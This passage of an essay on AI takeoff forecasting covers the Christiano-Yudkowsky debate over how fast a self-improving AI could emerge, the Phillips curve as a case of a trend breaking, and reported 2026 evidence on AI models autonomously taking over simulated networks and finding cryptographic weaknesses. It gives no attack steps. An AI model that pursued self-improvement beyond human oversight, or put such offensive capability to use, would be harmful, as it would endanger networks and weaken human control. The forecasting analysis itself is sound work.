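Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. Christiano explained this gap by saying that evolution was not selecting for effect on the planet. He argued that progress is continuous on whatever a process is optimizing and can be very fast on everything else. AI developers optimize for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to grow steadily.

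That answer is awkward for gradualists because it allows jumps in any ability that developers are not trying to improve. Some strategically relevant capabilities may be by-products of training for other work.

Christiano also named two conditions under which he would expect a fast takeoff. One was that people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to. The other was that self-improvement resembled computer Go, where a few individuals did most of the work until a rich company arrived. A sudden rise in spending could then compress many years of progress into a few.

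### The first finite number

Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs to improve itself far beyond human ability might halve every year. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but he did not think the gap between them would clearly exceed two years. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or about 13 years at Christiano's rate. For that to happen within two years, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks.

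Cotra had traced the disagreement to the first finite value of that time, which Christiano expected to be large and Yudkowsky fairly small. A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose the first system that could do it at all would need 16 years, and human researchers halve that figure every year. They can start the system at once or wait for a better one:

| Years of waiting | Years the AI then needs | Total |
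|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The quickest route is to wait about three and a half years and then start a system that needs 1 / ln 2, or about 1.44, years. The 1.44-year figure is the same for any starting value above it. On Christiano's curve, self-improving AI therefore becomes the fastest way forward when it still needs well over a year, long before a two-hour transformation is possible. If the first finite value is instead a week, starting immediately is fastest, and the change takes a week.

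The calculation treats people and AI as working separately, whereas Christiano thought the two together would be faster than either. Its result also depends on how fast humans make progress. If researchers halve the time every four months instead of every year, the 1.44 years become less than six months, which leaves much less time to react even though the curve is still smooth.

In November 2021 Christiano described what a large first value might look like. He gave a 10% chance that within five years a larger model built with known techniques would be clearly "on track" to improve itself and eventually take off, though slowly. He put the chance much higher if developers made a serious effort. The model would propose changes to itself with the judgment of "a dumb kid". Those five years ended in November 2026. METR estimates that AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October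 2025, which fits his expectation that a speed-up would begin while people were still heavily involved. But his curve is about AI working alone, and METR's estimate does not give a point on it, so Cotra's question is still open.

### A trend whose causes changed

A smooth trend can also fail because the conditions that produced it no longer hold. One commenter on the 2021 conversations gave the example of the Phillips curve, a line fitted to past data that linked low unemployment with high inflation. In 1967 and 1968 the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps each developed a theory to explain the link, and Friedman predicted that it would break down. In the recession of 1973–75, unemployment and inflation rose together.

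Their explanation was that the link depends on the inflation people expect. Suppose that inflation equals expected inflation plus one percentage point for every point that unemployment is below 5%. If people expect 2% inflation and the government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation is 3%. People then come to expect 3%, and the same unemployment rate brings 4% inflation, then 5% once they expect 4%. A line fitted to the years when expectations were stable would match those years well but forecast inflation badly once expectations began to rise.

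The commenter looked for a similar change in the causes of AI progress. OpenAI was rumored to be planning a next GPT model that was not much larger than GPT-3 but improved on it through other methods. Someone who extrapolated from size alone would expect a disappointing model, but the commenter expected a more impressive one. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are a clearer case, because reinforcement learning had become a major cause of progress that loss does not measure.

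Friedman's example causes problems for both sides. He predicted better than the people who extrapolated the trend by saying in advance which trend would break and why, whereas Yudkowsky said that some trends would break and mostly declined to say which.

### Finding software vulnerabilities

Breaking into computers is a strategic ability in which AI progress has been measured. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level security tasks in early 2024 to completing half.

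The institute also measures time horizons, using the time each task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

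Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. In a rough extrapolation from there, the faster trend reaches eight hours in the late summer of 2027 and the slower one in January 2029. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded in every attempt at all six of the institute's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Its horizon can't be estimated precisely from six tasks, few of them timed on people, but the model seems to have been more than a year ahead of the faster trend.

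AI Impacts would not call a one-year jump ahead of the trend even a moderate discontinuity, because that label requires a jump of at least ten years. But it would be serious for a bank that had used the trend to schedule its defenses, because the bank would have a year less to prepare.

The test was also running out of hard tasks. AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task, because without that limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. So it relied more on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, and a newer version soon completed another that no earlier system had completed.

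The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra, which is about two months newer, solved it in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to go unsolved "for a lot longer".

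Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Major step change" fairly describes a success rate that went from zero to 100% in about two months. But the rate counts only complete takeovers, so a model that gets most of the way to a takeover scores the same as one that makes no progress. For an older range with 32 steps, the institute also publishes the average number of steps each model completes, which is a better measure of whether the underlying skill jumped.

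Neither measure directly shows how much power GPT-6.2 Astra would have over real companies. Thesis9 notes that the model ran with its safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Anyone who followed the institute's results in 2025 knew that AI was getting better at this quickly, and weaker versions of the ability appeared first, as Christiano would expect. But the trend was a poor guide to when the full ability would arrive, and no one could infer from it what horizon a model would need to take over a well-defended network.

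The strategic effect also depends on who gets the ability first, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months lets the closed models handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. That lead is modest on the graph, but it is also about how long defenders have before attackers can run an equivalent model without anyone's permission.

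### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is a purer case of work that is useful only when it is complete. Suppose a cipher protects secrets worth $1 million, and the cost of breaking it starts at $1 quadrillion and falls tenfold every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For the first eight years, the progress is worth nothing to a thief. After nine years the thief breaks even, and after ten, reading the messages costs a tenth of what they are worth.

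In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics and are not affected.

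The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had learned of the progress much earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that the work was going much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it.

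There seems to have been no public trend line for this ability like the one the AI Security Institute had for hacking. Cryptographers publish records for the largest numbers anyone has factored and use them to choose key lengths, but these records reflect the best published methods and don't reveal unpublished weaknesses. The companies' "faster-than-expected" progress implies an expectation, but nobody has said what it was or how they arrived at it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot draw the curve even in hindsight.

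Much of cryptography relies on certain mathematical problems being hard, so general progress in mathematics was a warning of a sort. It gave people a reason to prepare, but not a date to prepare by. Many organizations were already preparing because a large quantum computer could break older encryption. The post-quantum standards were written for that threat, so a sensible schedule for adopting them followed forecasts of quantum hardware. Those forecasts could have been accurate and the schedule still too slow, because the danger came from mathematics. As with the Phillips curve, the trend depended on one cause while another was changing.

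A direct test of the ability gave the useful warning. The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they found the weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. That favors Christiano's view that a lesser version comes first. But the gap between the lesser version and the full one is uncertain, and even officials described it differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA, in its own statement, called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice.

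The lead is probably small as well. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, so a third laboratory could do the same. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

How abrupt this looked depended on when people found out about it. The companies and the NSA watched the progress for months, while almost everyone else learned of it in the first week of December. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new encryption. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.
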